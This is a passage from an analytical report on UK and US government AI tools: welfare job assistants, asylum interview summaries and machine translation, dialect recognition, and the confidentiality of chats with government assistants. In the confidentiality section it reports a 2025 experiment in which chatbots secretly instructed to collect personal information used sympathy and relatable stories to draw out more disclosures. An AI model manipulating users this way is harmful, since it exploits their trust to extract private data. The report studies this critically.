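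Claimants also report changes and meet their obligations through the same online system. When a cyber attack disrupted DWP's services in late November 2026, the department promised not to sanction people who could not attend appointments or update their details as a result (IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026)). Without that promise, the department could have mistaken the effects of the disruption for non-compliance.

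### The jobseeker agent and Work Hub

In January 2026 the British government chose Anthropic to help build an agent for GOV.UK, which will serve jobseekers first. Anthropic says the agent will give tailored careers advice, help people find training and guide them through government processes. It will remember earlier conversations, but users will control what it remembers and can opt out at any time.

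DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* called the agent "entirely optional" and expected a pilot later in 2026. By the end of November, the government did not appear to have announced the pilot's start. *UK To Trial AI Agents*, a news page from the software vendor FormusPro, gives late 2027 as the earliest date for a national rollout.

DWP's own tool is further along. In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced an AI work assistant to help people find jobs and write CVs. The Guardian's *Have you used the UK government’s new jobs AI tool?* reported that it would have a three-month online trial. In October, DWP's *Free careers support now available through Jobcentres* described an AI work assistant called Work Hub, which is probably the same tool. It is unclear whether Work Hub is connected to the Anthropic project.

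Work Hub belongs to a new jobs and careers service that openly combines support with monitoring. The UK government's *Building a Modern Employment Service* (2026) says the service will show DWP whether people on Universal Credit are doing the tasks they agreed to. When users switch between channels, their "context and story" will move with them. This saves people from repeating themselves, but a claimant might not want everything she told a careers assistant to reach her work coach.

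Suppose a claimant tells Work Hub that she spent only ten hours looking for work this week because she was depressed, when her commitment requires 35. A good adviser would tell her to ask her coach for a lighter commitment, which the rules allow. A coach who received the ten hours as a progress update, without the reason, might refer her for a sanction instead. DWP's two announcements do not make clear whether coaches will see conversations, only completed tasks, or nothing from Work Hub. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Work Hub chats in a sanction decision.

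The National Careers Service merged into the Department for Work and Pensions in October, and about 500 careers advisers moved to the department. Anyone can use them, whether or not they claim benefits. People who ask for careers advice may not realise that the adviser now works for the department that can sanction them.

In an earlier trial of AI job-matching, the government promised that claimants would not risk a sanction if they declined to take part, according to Robotics and Innovation's *UK’s Jobcentre Plus to trial AI-powered employment matchmaker*. That promise protects people who decline, but people who use a voluntary tool also need to know what will happen to their answers, which the promise does not cover.

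Optional tools can also become compulsory. From 2013, advisers could require jobseekers to register on Universal Jobmatch, the government's job site at the time, but could not require them to give the department access to their accounts. The Welfare Reform Act 2012 still allows DWP to require a claimant to create and maintain an online profile. A firm commitment for Work Hub would cover both whether claimants can refuse to use it and who can see their conversations.

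### AI tools for work coaches

DWP has also tried back-office tools for coaches. One prototype, a-cubed, used generative AI to summarise old notes and messages from claimants, answer coaches' questions about guidance and identify "genuine vulnerabilities". In *Automated welfare embraces generative AI*, Anna Dent objects that claimants supply this information because they may lose money if they don't, and that coaches record it with the rules on compliance in mind. A summary would carry over that bias, and claimants might never learn what it contained. Press reports in January 2025 said DWP had dropped the prototype.

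The department later tested an AI transcription system in a working jobcentre from January to April 2026, under a £30,000 contract with the company Beam. The contract notice from DWP (2026) lists the aims as reducing note-taking for coaches, making records clearer and more consistent, and helping colleagues to "get up to speed more quickly". DWP has also asked suppliers about tools that can summarise and translate conversations, without committing to buy one.

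A transcript could help a claimant by showing, for example, that she told her coach her son would be in hospital on the day of her next appointment. But it could also record her mentioning that she turned down a shift, and a decision maker could read her exact words months later. Summaries are more dangerous, because a short one might include the missed appointment but leave out the reason for it.

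DWP has told Parliament that it will not use AI to replace human judgement in denying a payment and that a person always makes the final decision. That safeguard is important, but the person could still rely on a bad summary. Claimants need to see and correct the record before anyone uses it against them.

Probation has gone further with the same technology. Probation officers help people rebuild their lives after an offence, but they can also start the process of returning someone to prison. By March 2026 the Ministry of Justice had given every officer a tool that transcribes their meetings with people on probation. The ministry estimates that the tool will save about 450,000 hours a year, according to the National Audit Office's *AI transcription tool used by probation officers highlights opportunities*. Officers report that they engage better with people when they aren't taking notes.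 The ministry is exploring the tool's use by the police, who might be interested in what someone says candidly about old friends.

### The case for one system

Completely separating help from enforcement would also hurt people. Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after a disabled person, stops entirely when the carer earns more than a weekly limit. In the year to April 2026, the limit was £196 and the benefit was worth £83.30 a week. A carer who earned £197 every week for a year would have had to repay £4,332, although she had earned only £52 over the limit in total. If the Department for Work and Pensions had noticed after four weeks and warned her, she would have had to repay £333.

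Many carers have built up debts like this, even though DWP often had tax data showing their earnings. An assistant without access to that data could explain the limit but could not warn a carer who had just crossed it. DWP has tested sending text messages to carers, one of six innovations the National Audit Office examined in October 2026.

Another of the six is a DWP model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in before payments stop. DWP itself estimates that the model keeps an extra 715 cases a month out of arrears and saves the work of 49 full-time staff, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*. Early action plausibly helps both the parent who pays and the family that depends on the money.

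Checks can also limit a debt by finding an error early. DWP is testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, and staff make the decisions. The department credits its reviews with saving £1.7 billion, while critics say only 21% of them find an error (IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026)). Better selection could spare some people whose claims are correct from being reviewed, but not if people come to fear that asking an assistant a question will get them selected.

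A project in Liverpool offers a way to combine public data without threatening people's benefits. From January 2027, government engineers will work with the city region to find out whether linking public records can help advisers spot young people who need support. The partners have to agree data-sharing and privacy terms before they use personal information, and trained professionals will make the decisions (Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026)). The Department for Work and Pensions would need stricter limits if it joined because, unlike the city region, it can stop people's Universal Credit.

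Most of these benefits only require data to pass from the agency to the assistant. The agency can give the assistant earnings records so that it can warn the carer, without receiving what she says in the conversation. The agency loses little information this way, because it already holds the records that show the overpayment and can act on them itself. It does lose admissions of things recorded nowhere else, such as cash work.

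The warning itself is harder to keep out of enforcement. If the carer ignores the warning and keeps claiming, DWP can use it, like a letter, to show that she knew about the limit.

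## Machine translation and AI summaries in asylum procedures

An asylum seeker who says the police beat him for joining a protest usually has no document to prove it, because the police had no reason to record the beating. His claim depends mostly on his own account and whether an official believes it. He often gives that account through an interpreter, and in Britain a language model may then summarise the interview transcript for the official who decides.

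### Why an asylum claim depends on the applicant's words

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026, sets out the test for refugee status. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, applicants first have to show, on the balance of probabilities, that they have a characteristic such as a political opinion or a religion and that they fear persecution because of it. The official then assesses whether there is a reasonable likelihood that they would be persecuted if they returned, and has to consider everything that could bear on the answer, however slight.

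Officials decide whether to believe an applicant partly by checking whether his account is consistent. In Britain the applicant has a short screening interview and later a longer substantive interview, in which he explains his claim in full. The official can compare the two accounts with each other, with any written statement and with the Home Office's information about his country. The Independent describes two Honduran sisters who said a gang had threatened to kill their families. The Home Office refused them asylum in 2023 because it found their accounts "inconsistent and unsupported by documentary evidence".

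Honest people also contradict themselves, especially about dates and frightening events. A contradiction in the file looks the same whether it came from the applicant, the interpreter or a computer program.

### What an interpreter owes

The Home Office usually pays the interpreter, but she serves neither side. Her job is to translate everything the applicant and the official say, without adding, omitting or improving anything. If the applicant gives two different dates for his arrest, she has to translate both, even if she is sure he misspoke. She can't quietly correct him, because that would be acting as his advocate, or tell the official that the applicant's accent doesn't sound Syrian, because that would be acting as an investigator.

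An interpreter can ask questions and stay neutral. When a word has two meanings, a good interpreter tells both sides that she needs to clarify it and what she is asking. Translation software can also ask for clarification, but most products use the more likely meaning without asking.

Dari, one of Afghanistan's two main languages, uses the same word for "he" and "she", so software translating it into English may have to guess. If a gay man from Kabul says that his partner visited him at night and the software guesses "she", the translation turns his partner into a woman. If other answers refer to the partner as "he", the man also appears to have changed his story. A human interpreter can make the same mistake, but she can remember what he said an hour earlier and ask if she is unsure.

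Human interpreters sometimes speak a different dialect from the applicant, and some Eritrean refugees in Europe have accused interpreters of ties to the government the refugees fled. Applicants who don't trust the interpreter may leave out the most important part of their claim. Machine translation avoids the risk of an interpreter with such ties, but applicants may reasonably wonder who receives the recording.

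### How a mistranslation becomes a refusal

In Mexico and parts of Central America, *mi jefe*, literally "my boss", is also colloquial for "my father". The Guardian reported in 2023 that a translation tool had rendered it as "my boss" when an asylum seeker described her father in her application, and that the United States refused her claim. The report relied on Respond Crisis Translation, a network of translators who work on such cases, rather than a published judgment.

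A single mistranslated word could damage an asylum claim, for example if a woman's written application says "my employer" where she meant "my father". Asylum law protects people from persecution for particular reasons, and violence by an employer looks like a labour dispute or an ordinary crime. Violence by a father may support a claim based on her family or her position as a woman, although American authorities have repeatedly changed their position on such claims. If she then says "my father" at her interview, the official sees that someone else is named in her application, and her correct answer counts against her.

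Rest of World reported a similar case the same year. A woman from Afghanistan had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but an automated tool had changed "I" to "we" in her written statement. A judge treated the difference as a reason to reject her claim, and a Pashto translator found the error only later.

One translator estimated that 40% of Afghan asylum cases had problems caused by machine translation. Articles about these cases often repeat this figure, in two different forms, but it is not a measured error rate. The tools in these reports date from 2023 or earlier, before large language models had improved translation considerably.

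### How machines compare with human interpreters

Little public evidence shows how well current systems would handle an asylum interview in Dari, Pashto or Tigrinya, the most widely spoken language of Eritrea. FLORES+, a standard translation test, includes all three, but its material is written sentences from sources such as Wikinews and a travel guide. A frightened man describing his arrest in a regional dialect is harder to translate. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared machines with human interpreters in real asylum interviews in these languages.

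The accuracy of machine translation can vary widely by language. In a 2021 study by Breena Taira and colleagues, native speakers judged Google Translate's versions of hospital discharge instructions. The overall meaning was preserved in 94% of the Spanish translations but only 67.5% of those in Farsi, the Iranian form of Persian and a close relative of Dari. Today's systems would probably score higher, but the gap may well remain because developers have far less text and speech for some languages.

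Human interpreters make mistakes too. Glenn Flores and colleagues (2012) recorded 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to American children's emergency departments. They judged that 12% of the errors made by professional interpreters could have had medical consequences, compared with 22% for untrained stand-ins such as relatives. For professionals with at least 100 hours of training, the figure was 2%. These are shares of the errors, not of everything the interpreters said, so they can't be compared directly with the Google Translate figures. They do suggest that replacing an untrained relative with good software may help, but that replacing a well-trained interpreter is much riskier.

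A high average accuracy can also mislead. If an interview has 150 important answers and each independently has a 1% chance of a serious translation error, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99<sup>150</sup>, or about 78%. This applies equally to human and machine translation, so the applicant needs a chance to check the record.

Britain is gradually introducing a system that transcribes substantive interviews, but has not announced that software will replace interpreters at them. The legal opinion found no public information on how accurate the system is for different nationalities, and cited American research in which speech recognition made more errors with some racial groups than others.

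### Translated documents

Applicants and their witnesses use AI too. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes an asylum appeal that the First-tier Tribunal decided on 5 October 2026. A witness had written a letter certifying that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. The letter ended with an offer to adapt the text into a formal affidavit, which made the judge suspect that a chatbot had produced it.

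The witness said that he had written the letter in Arabic, used ChatGPT to translate it and asked his daughter to compare the two versions. The Home Office's representative did not argue that the letter deserved less weight because of the translation. The judge was more critical of the appellant's solicitors, who had filed the letter without noticing the stray sentence.

This seems a sensible way to treat a machine translation, because the witness kept the original, someone who knew both languages checked it, and he could answer questions about it at the hearing. Someone alone in detention may have nobody who can check a translation.

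### Dialect recognition in Germany

Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software since 2017 to help work out where applicants without reliable papers come from. The applicant speaks for about two minutes, typically describing a picture. The software compares the recording with samples of different dialects and gives a probability for each, such as 70% for Levantine Arabic and 20% for Iraqi Arabic. The result goes into the file, and an official can ask the applicant about it at the interview.

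In 2018 the German government put the software's error rate for the main Arabic dialects at about 15%. If 1,000 people say they are Syrian and speak Levantine Arabic, 950 of them are telling the truth, and the software is right 85% of the time for both groups, its results would contradict about 143 true claims and 43 false ones. More than three-quarters of the people whose claims were contradicted would be telling the truth.

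Even a correct result does not prove nationality. People speak Levantine Arabic in Lebanon and Jordan as well as Syria, and a Syrian Kurd may speak Arabic as a second language. Someone who has spent years in a refugee camp may have picked up the neighbours' accent.

Human experts have the same difficulty. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court criticised language reports on two people who said they were Somali, because the analysts had also commented on the claimants' knowledge of Somalia without showing the expertise to do so. Germany rightly treats its software's result as one indication among several, but officials may find it hard to ignore a percentage that looks exact.

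### The Home Office's two tools

Britain's best-documented asylum tools are back-office systems that process text after the interview. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) uses a language model to write short summaries of interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search (APS) is a chat program that finds and summarises the Home Office's notes on conditions in particular countries.

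The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports pilots of both in 2024:

| | Case summaries (ACS) | Policy search (APS) |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Officials with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Officials without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with / without it | 334 / 95 | 270 / 214 |
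| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Respondents who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes amounted to 32% of the time officials spent reviewing a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. APS saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the official wrote the decision. The officials logged these times themselves, and the Home Office chose units based on availability rather than how well they represented the whole service.

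Technical specialists read every summary before officials could use it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead in the ordinary way. Of the officials who used the remaining summaries, 23% were not fully confident in the information. That figure appears to come from the survey with 26 responses, which would make it about six people. A second survey drew six replies, and the Home Office left it out. Only 42% of respondents thought the summaries gave them the right amount of information.

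Users of APS said it gave enough information and references for 82% of their queries. In the survey, 79% were confident that it represented the country notes accurately, and 5%, or about two people, were not. The Home Office did not report an independent measure of APS's accuracy.

The department found no sign that either tool made decisions better or worse. Its quality reviewers checked a sample of decisions and passed a similar proportion with and without the tools, but the evaluation does not give the sample size. It also had too few cases to test for differences between most groups of applicants.

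This result has a more serious weakness for ACS because specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the pilot could not show what happens when a busy official relies on a bad summary. The Home Office described the pilots as small and recommended a full evaluation after deployment.

### What happened after the rollout

The Home Office gave APS to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025 and ACS from April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 after a six-month investigation, identifies the underlying model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model might make fewer mistakes.

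Home Office specialists checked 203 live AI summaries of asylum interviews between April and July. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 139 passed and 45 (22%) failed. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. If only those 30 are counted as failures, the failure rate is 15%.

Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the comparison is uncertain because the Home Office may not have used the same standard in the pilot and the live checks. In the live checks, a summary failed if specialists found it useless for getting to know the case or scored it two or lower for factual consistency. They also scored relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but according to Illingworth, a low relevance score could not make a summary fail. The failure rate may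 therefore miss summaries that are accurate but omit an important fact, such as the applicant's arrest.

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the campaigners' calculation that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. The campaigners assumed that officials processed about 70,000 cases in four months. That looks high, since only 62,171 cases were waiting for a first decision at the end of September 2025. The Home Office has not disclosed the number of summaries. If there were 20,000, specialists would have checked about 1%, which is still a small share for a tool with a failure rate of 15% or more.

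Oversight of APS is even weaker. According to the same article, Anna Turley, the minister responsible for asylum, confirmed in August that testing of the tool had stopped. Officials can report bad summaries from ACS to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months, but Illingworth points out that voluntary reports are a poor measure of the number of errors.

The overall figures do not show the promised gains in speed. Open Rights Group found that first decisions per month had fallen by about 42% since April compared with the same period in 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had risen by 29%. Staffing or policy could explain both changes, so they don't prove that the tools fail to save time.

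### Does human review solve the problem?

Ministers' main answer to these concerns is that a person decides every claim. In April 2026 Alex Norris, then the asylum minister, told Parliament that officials could not use ACS to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). A ministerial reply in *Asylum* adds that officials must read all the evidence before deciding, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted to support a claim.

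If officials read the transcript as well as the summary, they should catch many errors. An official who reads "arrested in 2019" in the summary and "arrested in 2021" in the transcript can correct the date. The summary would then help officials follow the transcript, as an abstract helps readers follow a long article. Some users in the pilot described it similarly, as a refresher.

But the tool saves time on the reading that is supposed to catch its mistakes. Officials may have saved some of the 23 minutes by reading faster with a better idea of the case and some by skipping pages, but the pilot did not separate the two. The designers also left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot simple, so an official who doubted a sentence in the summary had to search up to 50 pages for its source.

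Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that officials have no duty to verify the AI's output against the original. Officials do have a duty to read everything, which in principle should have much the same effect, but they could read a transcript without checking the summary against it line by line. Wrong chatbot suggestions misled even the experienced caseworkers in Los Angeles, and asylum officials have often spent less time in the job. A 2026 inspection, reported by the Electronic Immigration Network, found that officials who left had typically stayed about 11 months.

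Omissions are especially hard to notice. The legal opinion cites research finding that language models can give too much weight to the beginning and end of a text and lose information in the middle. They can also miss what a speaker implies. A woman who says that soldiers "kept her until morning" may be describing a rape she can't bring herself to name. A summary saying that soldiers detained her overnight would be accurate but would leave out the most important part of what she was trying to tell the official.

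Checking a summary against the transcript, however carefully, cannot catch a translation error. If the interpreter mistakenly said that the gay man from Kabul had a girlfriend, the English transcript contains "she", an accurate summary repeats it, and nobody who reads only English can spot the mistake. The applicant could spot it, but Turley has confirmed that the Home Office does not specifically tell applicants that it has used AI, and they do not see the summary.

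The strongest argument for the Home Office is that officials have always made private notes, which applicants don't correct before a decision, and that human work has flaws too. *Regular procedure*, a chapter on Britain in the Asylum Information Database, reports that only 52% of decisions met the Home Office's own standards in 2024. The National Audit Office later found significant errors or failures in 42% of sampled decisions. A good summary might help a tired official notice something she would otherwise miss.

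An AI summary is comparable to an official's own notes only if the official has read the transcript properly, as she would have to do to take notes on it. An official can receive a summary without having read the transcript or conducted the interview. Human review reduces the risk, probably by a lot when the official is careful, but it doesn't replace a check by the applicant, who is the only person who knows what happened.

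### The legal opinion and the courts

The March 2026 opinion concludes that using the tools without telling applicants is likely to be unlawful. It argues that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants that it uses AI, explain how, and give them the summaries. It also identifies a breach of data protection law if the summaries contain inaccurate personal data and applicants get no chance to correct them.

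The opinion's other main arguments depend more on how officials behave. An official who relies on a summary that omits a material fact fails to consider relevant evidence, and a decision based on a false summary may rest on a material error of fact. The Home Office also has a duty to make reasonable enquiries into the tools' accuracy. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits returning people to torture, requires a rigorous assessment of the risk. The opinion expresses doubt that a process with unchecked errors is rigorous enough.

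Johari (2026) similarly argues, about asylum authorities generally, that a search tool finds existing words, whereas a generative model reconstructs testimony in new ones. Johari adds that the duty not to return people to persecution already requires fair procedures, so this requirement applies even while some of the EU's AI rules are postponed.

These remain arguments, as no court appears to have decided whether ACS or APS is lawful. Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions. An applicant would have trouble challenging either tool in court, because they would first have to find out that an official used a summary and then show that it affected the result.

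The closest case so far concerns a Moroccan woman who fled with her child after, by her account, a forced child marriage, rape and years of domestic abuse. The Home Office refused her asylum claim, citing a country policy document that the court could not find. A senior judge suggested that AI might have invented it, according to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use*. Human Trafficking Search's *UK Home Office used “AI-hallucinated” evidence to deny asylum* adds that the court that heard her first appeal had also relied on the document.

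The judge inferred that AI had been used, and nothing reported about the case links it to APS. Whatever produced the citation, neither the official nor the first judge seems to have opened the document. The Home Office designed APS assuming that officials would open the full country note, and this case suggests they don't always do so.

An appeal gives the applicant a chance to correct the record in person, but judges are also beginning to use AI. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges have received training on a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, which can summarise evidence and list the disputed issues. They are not allowed to use it for analysis and remain responsible for their decisions. If a Home Office refusal repeated an error from ACS and the judge's summary drew on that refusal, the summary could present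 the error as an established fact.

The Home Office's OpenAI-based asylum tools may be inspected before there is a judgment on them. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information on the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The inspector has not confirmed an investigation, but had already found that one tool varied in effectiveness and reliability.

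### The right to an interpreter and to correct the record

The EU's Asylum Procedures Regulation, which has applied since 12 June 2026, requires authorities to provide an interpreter when they cannot communicate properly with the applicant without one. Authorities must also make an audio recording of the personal interview and keep a report or transcript in the file. Before deciding the claim, they must let the applicant comment on mistranslations, misunderstandings and factual errors in that report or transcript.

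If an authority in the EU used AI to write the official report of an interview, this right would cover the report. The right might not cover a separate summary for the official's own use, so an authority could avoid correction by calling the text an internal aid.

Britain is no longer bound by EU asylum law. Its Immigration Rules require the Home Office to provide an interpreter at public expense wherever necessary, and to choose one who can ensure appropriate communication. The applicant can correct the interview record, and he or his lawyer can obtain the transcript and the audio recording.

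In *R (Dirshe) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that the Home Office could not fairly refuse to let asylum applicants tape their interviews when they attended without a lawyer or an interpreter of their own, since they would otherwise have no adequate way to challenge the interview record. The same reasoning applies naturally to a summary of the interview, although no court has yet extended it that far.

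A right to correct the transcript is of little use to someone who can't read English and has no lawyer. They need someone to read the important parts back to them in their own language while they can still correct them. An interpreter could do this for a one-page summary in perhaps ten minutes, less than half of the 23 minutes the tool saves.

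## Confidentiality: who can use what people tell the assistant

An asylum seeker knows that the official across the table will use his answers to decide his claim. Someone who types a question to a government chatbot late at night may not realise that she is telling the state anything. What the state can do with her words depends on four protections that are easy to confuse:

- **Confidentiality** is a duty not to pass on what someone has said, apart from exceptions she could have known about beforehand. Doctors owe it to their patients.
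- **Privilege** is a right to keep a communication out of legal proceedings even when a court could otherwise order someone to produce it. In England it covers talks with a lawyer but not with a doctor, so a judge can order a doctor to break a confidence.
- **Data security** keeps information away from people who have no permission to see it, for example through encryption.
- **Purpose limitation** stops an organisation that collected information for one purpose from using it for an incompatible one.

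An assistant can be secure without being confidential. A police evidence room has locks, cameras and a log of every visitor, but the police can use everything in it. Encryption stops a thief from reading a chat, but not an official who has the key and the legal authority to read it.

### An admission typed into GOV.UK Chat

Suppose the claimant in Leeds opens GOV.UK Chat in June 2026, admits that she never declared her live-in boyfriend, and asks what to do. The Government Digital Service (GDS) explains what it does with such a message in the 7 October 2025 version of its *GOV.UK Chat* privacy notice.

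That version was for people testing the chatbot on iPhones, and the Government Digital Service has probably revised it since. Its *GOV.UK Chat* landing page for the notice now describes the chatbot as available to app users in general. Freelance Informer's *Self-employed* quoted slightly different wording after the launch, but it still included the link to the user's login and the 12 months of storage.

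The claimant's message gets through the pattern filter because an admission, unlike a phone number, has no standard format. At the launch, the Government Digital Service (GDS) claimed that the system filters out any personal information people provide, but its *GOV.UK Chat* terms (2025) promise to remove only certain common forms of personal data, and users have to agree not to enter any. If someone enters personal data anyway and the filter misses it, the system processes it. According to DSIT, the software saves a question to a database before the language model answers it. A later check may block an answer that repeats personal data, but by then GDS has stored the question.

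The Government Digital Service groups her messages using a code from GOV.UK One Login, the account she uses to sign in. This lets her return to an earlier conversation, but it also means her messages aren't anonymous, even when they contain no name. Its *GOV.UK app privacy notice* says that the app collects the email address behind the login, and many email addresses contain a name.

If she clears her history, the message disappears from her phone, but GDS keeps its own copy for 12 months. She can ask GDS to erase that copy earlier, though GDS can refuse if it still has a justification for keeping it.

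GDS encrypts the stored chats, and only authorised members of its AI team can read them. Anthropic has no access. These are good protections against a hacker or a curious official, but they don't prevent lawful disclosure. GDS will share data if the law requires it, "for example, by court order, or to prevent fraud or other crime". A court order clearly requires disclosure, but the words about fraud are harder to interpret, because British law often permits such disclosures without requiring them. The Data Protection Act 2018, for instance, relaxes several of its rules when an organisation discloses data to help detect crime or collect tax, but doesn't oblige it to disclose anything.

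Purpose limitation gives the claimant only partial protection, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats detecting crime as compatible with the purpose for which data was originally collected. GDS relies on users' consent to process their chats, so it would also have to show that it could not reasonably be expected to ask for the claimant's consent again. Investigators could easily argue that asking would tip her off.

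GDS is not known to have given a chat to fraud investigators, and it does not run the benefits system. But the claimant can't tell from the notice whether GDS would hand over her message at the benefits department's request or only under a court order.

Another British department, the Department for Business and Trade, keeps much less. Its *Privacy notice for testing of the AI assistant*, which covers a tool for exporters, says that transcripts are kept for up to 90 days and that data identifying someone is removed within 30. The notice does allow sharing with other departments, and it warns users that the department may have to release their messages under freedom of information law, although that law generally protects personal data.

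### What two American agencies do with chats

An IRS chatbot answers general questions and can pass taxpayers with international issues to an employee, according to a privacy assessment approved in June (IRS, 2026). Once the taxpayer has proved her identity, the employee can open and change her account and record the chat in her case file.

The service also sends data to the IRS's Compliance Data Warehouse, a research database, and discloses some personal information outside the agency. The assessment does not identify the outside recipients or specify whether the warehouse receives whole conversations. Under the privacy statement, users who provide information implicitly consent to its use in answering their request. That consent does not obviously cover compliance research, though the IRS may have other legal grounds for it.

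When it assessed an earlier chatbot, the IRS (2023) acknowledged that a warning not to enter personal data cannot stop people from entering it. Names and addresses are difficult to mask because they follow no fixed pattern, so the agency planned to improve the masking by capturing what taxpayers typed for a month, including the personal data it wanted to mask. In the IRS's tax collection chats, staff can act on a taxpayer's account based on what she writes, but she has no access to the transcript later unless she saved a copy.

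WJLTA's *Who is Emma?* (2020) pointed out that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) stored live chats from the Emma service for 13 months and allowed staff to share them on a "need to know" basis. The department saw no privacy impact from sharing because nothing went to external entities. But it counted Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) as internal, since ICE and the agency that runs Emma both belong to DHS. ICE deports people, so it is the recipient an immigrant would worry about most.

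### Why people confide in machines

In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues tested whether people open up more to a computer than to a person. A virtual interviewer asked participants about their health and feelings. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer were less afraid of disclosing things, tried less hard to make a good impression and showed more sadness. These differences depended more on what participants believed than on whether a computer or a person was actually in control.

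Participants could relax because they thought nobody was judging them. The claimant in Leeds may feel the same about GOV.UK Chat, but a member of the AI team could read her message the next day.

A chatbot's manner also affects how much people reveal. In 2025 Xiao Zhan and colleagues published an experiment with 502 people, some of whom talked to chatbots secretly instructed to collect personal information. These chatbots obtained much more of it than ordinary ones did. A friendly approach worked best. The chatbot offered sympathy and relatable stories in return, and people found this less of a threat to their privacy than blunter questioning. No government is known to instruct its assistant this way, but a warm tone meant only to be polite could have some of the same effect.

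People seem to be warier when they know the state is asking. In 2019 the US Census Bureau sent a test census to about 480,000 households, with a citizenship question on half the forms. The question made almost no difference to the overall response rate, but in areas with more noncitizens, fewer households returned the forms that included it, even though federal law bars the bureau from giving individual answers to immigration authorities.

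None of these experiments tested a government chatbot, and the census test counted replies without measuring how honest they were. It is still plausible that people will tell an agency's chatbot things they would not tell its officials.

### Kevin Euceda's therapy notes

The closest human precedent comes from a shelter for migrant children. Kevin Euceda arrived in the United States from Honduras in 2017, when he was 17. The government placed him in a shelter and required him to see a therapist. He thought she would keep what he told her confidential, Hannah Dreier reported in the Washington Post in February 2020.

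He told his therapist that the gang MS-13 had taken over his home after his grandmother died, and that he had sold drugs for it and seen its members torture and kill people. The therapist put this in a report for the Office of Refugee Resettlement, the part of the health department that looks after children who arrive alone. The office moved him to a secure facility, and his records reached ICE. In 2018 the two agencies formalized their information sharing in an agreement.

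When Euceda sought asylum, ICE's lawyers used the therapist's notes in immigration court as evidence that he was dangerous. He had spent more than two years in custody by the time the Post published his story. The American Psychological Association called for an immediate end to the practice.

His disclosures could have helped him, because a gang had used him as a child and that was part of why he needed protection. But he had made them to someone he thought was there to treat him, without a lawyer to help him explain how much choice he had.

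The notes were shared through official channels, without a security breach, in an arrangement the Post described as technically legal. American federal courts recognise a privilege for psychotherapy, but immigration courts have looser rules of evidence, and the privilege did not keep his notes out. He was harmed because the notes were not kept confidential and because records made for his treatment were used for deportation.

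A therapist who learns how ICE uses her notes can warn the next child she treats or write less down, but an assistant that saves transcripts keeps every word, including anything the user later takes back.

### Tax records and immigration enforcement

The government had already begun to pass such records to ICE when Euceda spoke, but taxpayers had given the IRS their addresses years before another agency wanted them. The IRS had long encouraged immigrants without legal status to file returns, and section 6103 of the tax code protected what they filed. Congress strengthened that section after President Nixon's administration abused tax records during the Watergate scandal.

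In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS agreed that ICE could ask the IRS for the addresses of people under criminal investigation. The acting IRS commissioner resigned. *The IRS Is Building a Vast System* (Asher-Schapiro, 2025) reported that engineers were building a system to answer such requests automatically. The agency's top lawyer refused a request for more than seven million addresses because he considered it unlawful, and he lost his post two days later.

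That summer ICE asked the IRS about 1.28 million people, and the IRS supplied 47,289 records, about 3.7%. The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* reports that the IRS accepted a request if the address field contained any five- or nine-digit number, even if it was not a real postcode. ICE also named the same contact person in every case, according to MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026).

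The federal appeals court in Washington has ruled on the exchange twice. In February 2026 it denied a request from immigrants' groups to block the agreement. The court reasoned that section 6103 lets the IRS disclose an address for a criminal investigation in response to a valid request, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* notes that the judges did not decide whether the agencies had followed the rules in practice.

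On 8 September a different panel ruled against the government on that question. A valid request must include the taxpayer's address and specific reasons why the information is relevant, and the IRS had released records without properly checking either. The court therefore upheld a November 2025 injunction that stops the IRS from using the procedure. The court also warned that officials who wilfully break section 6103 face civil and criminal penalties, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*.

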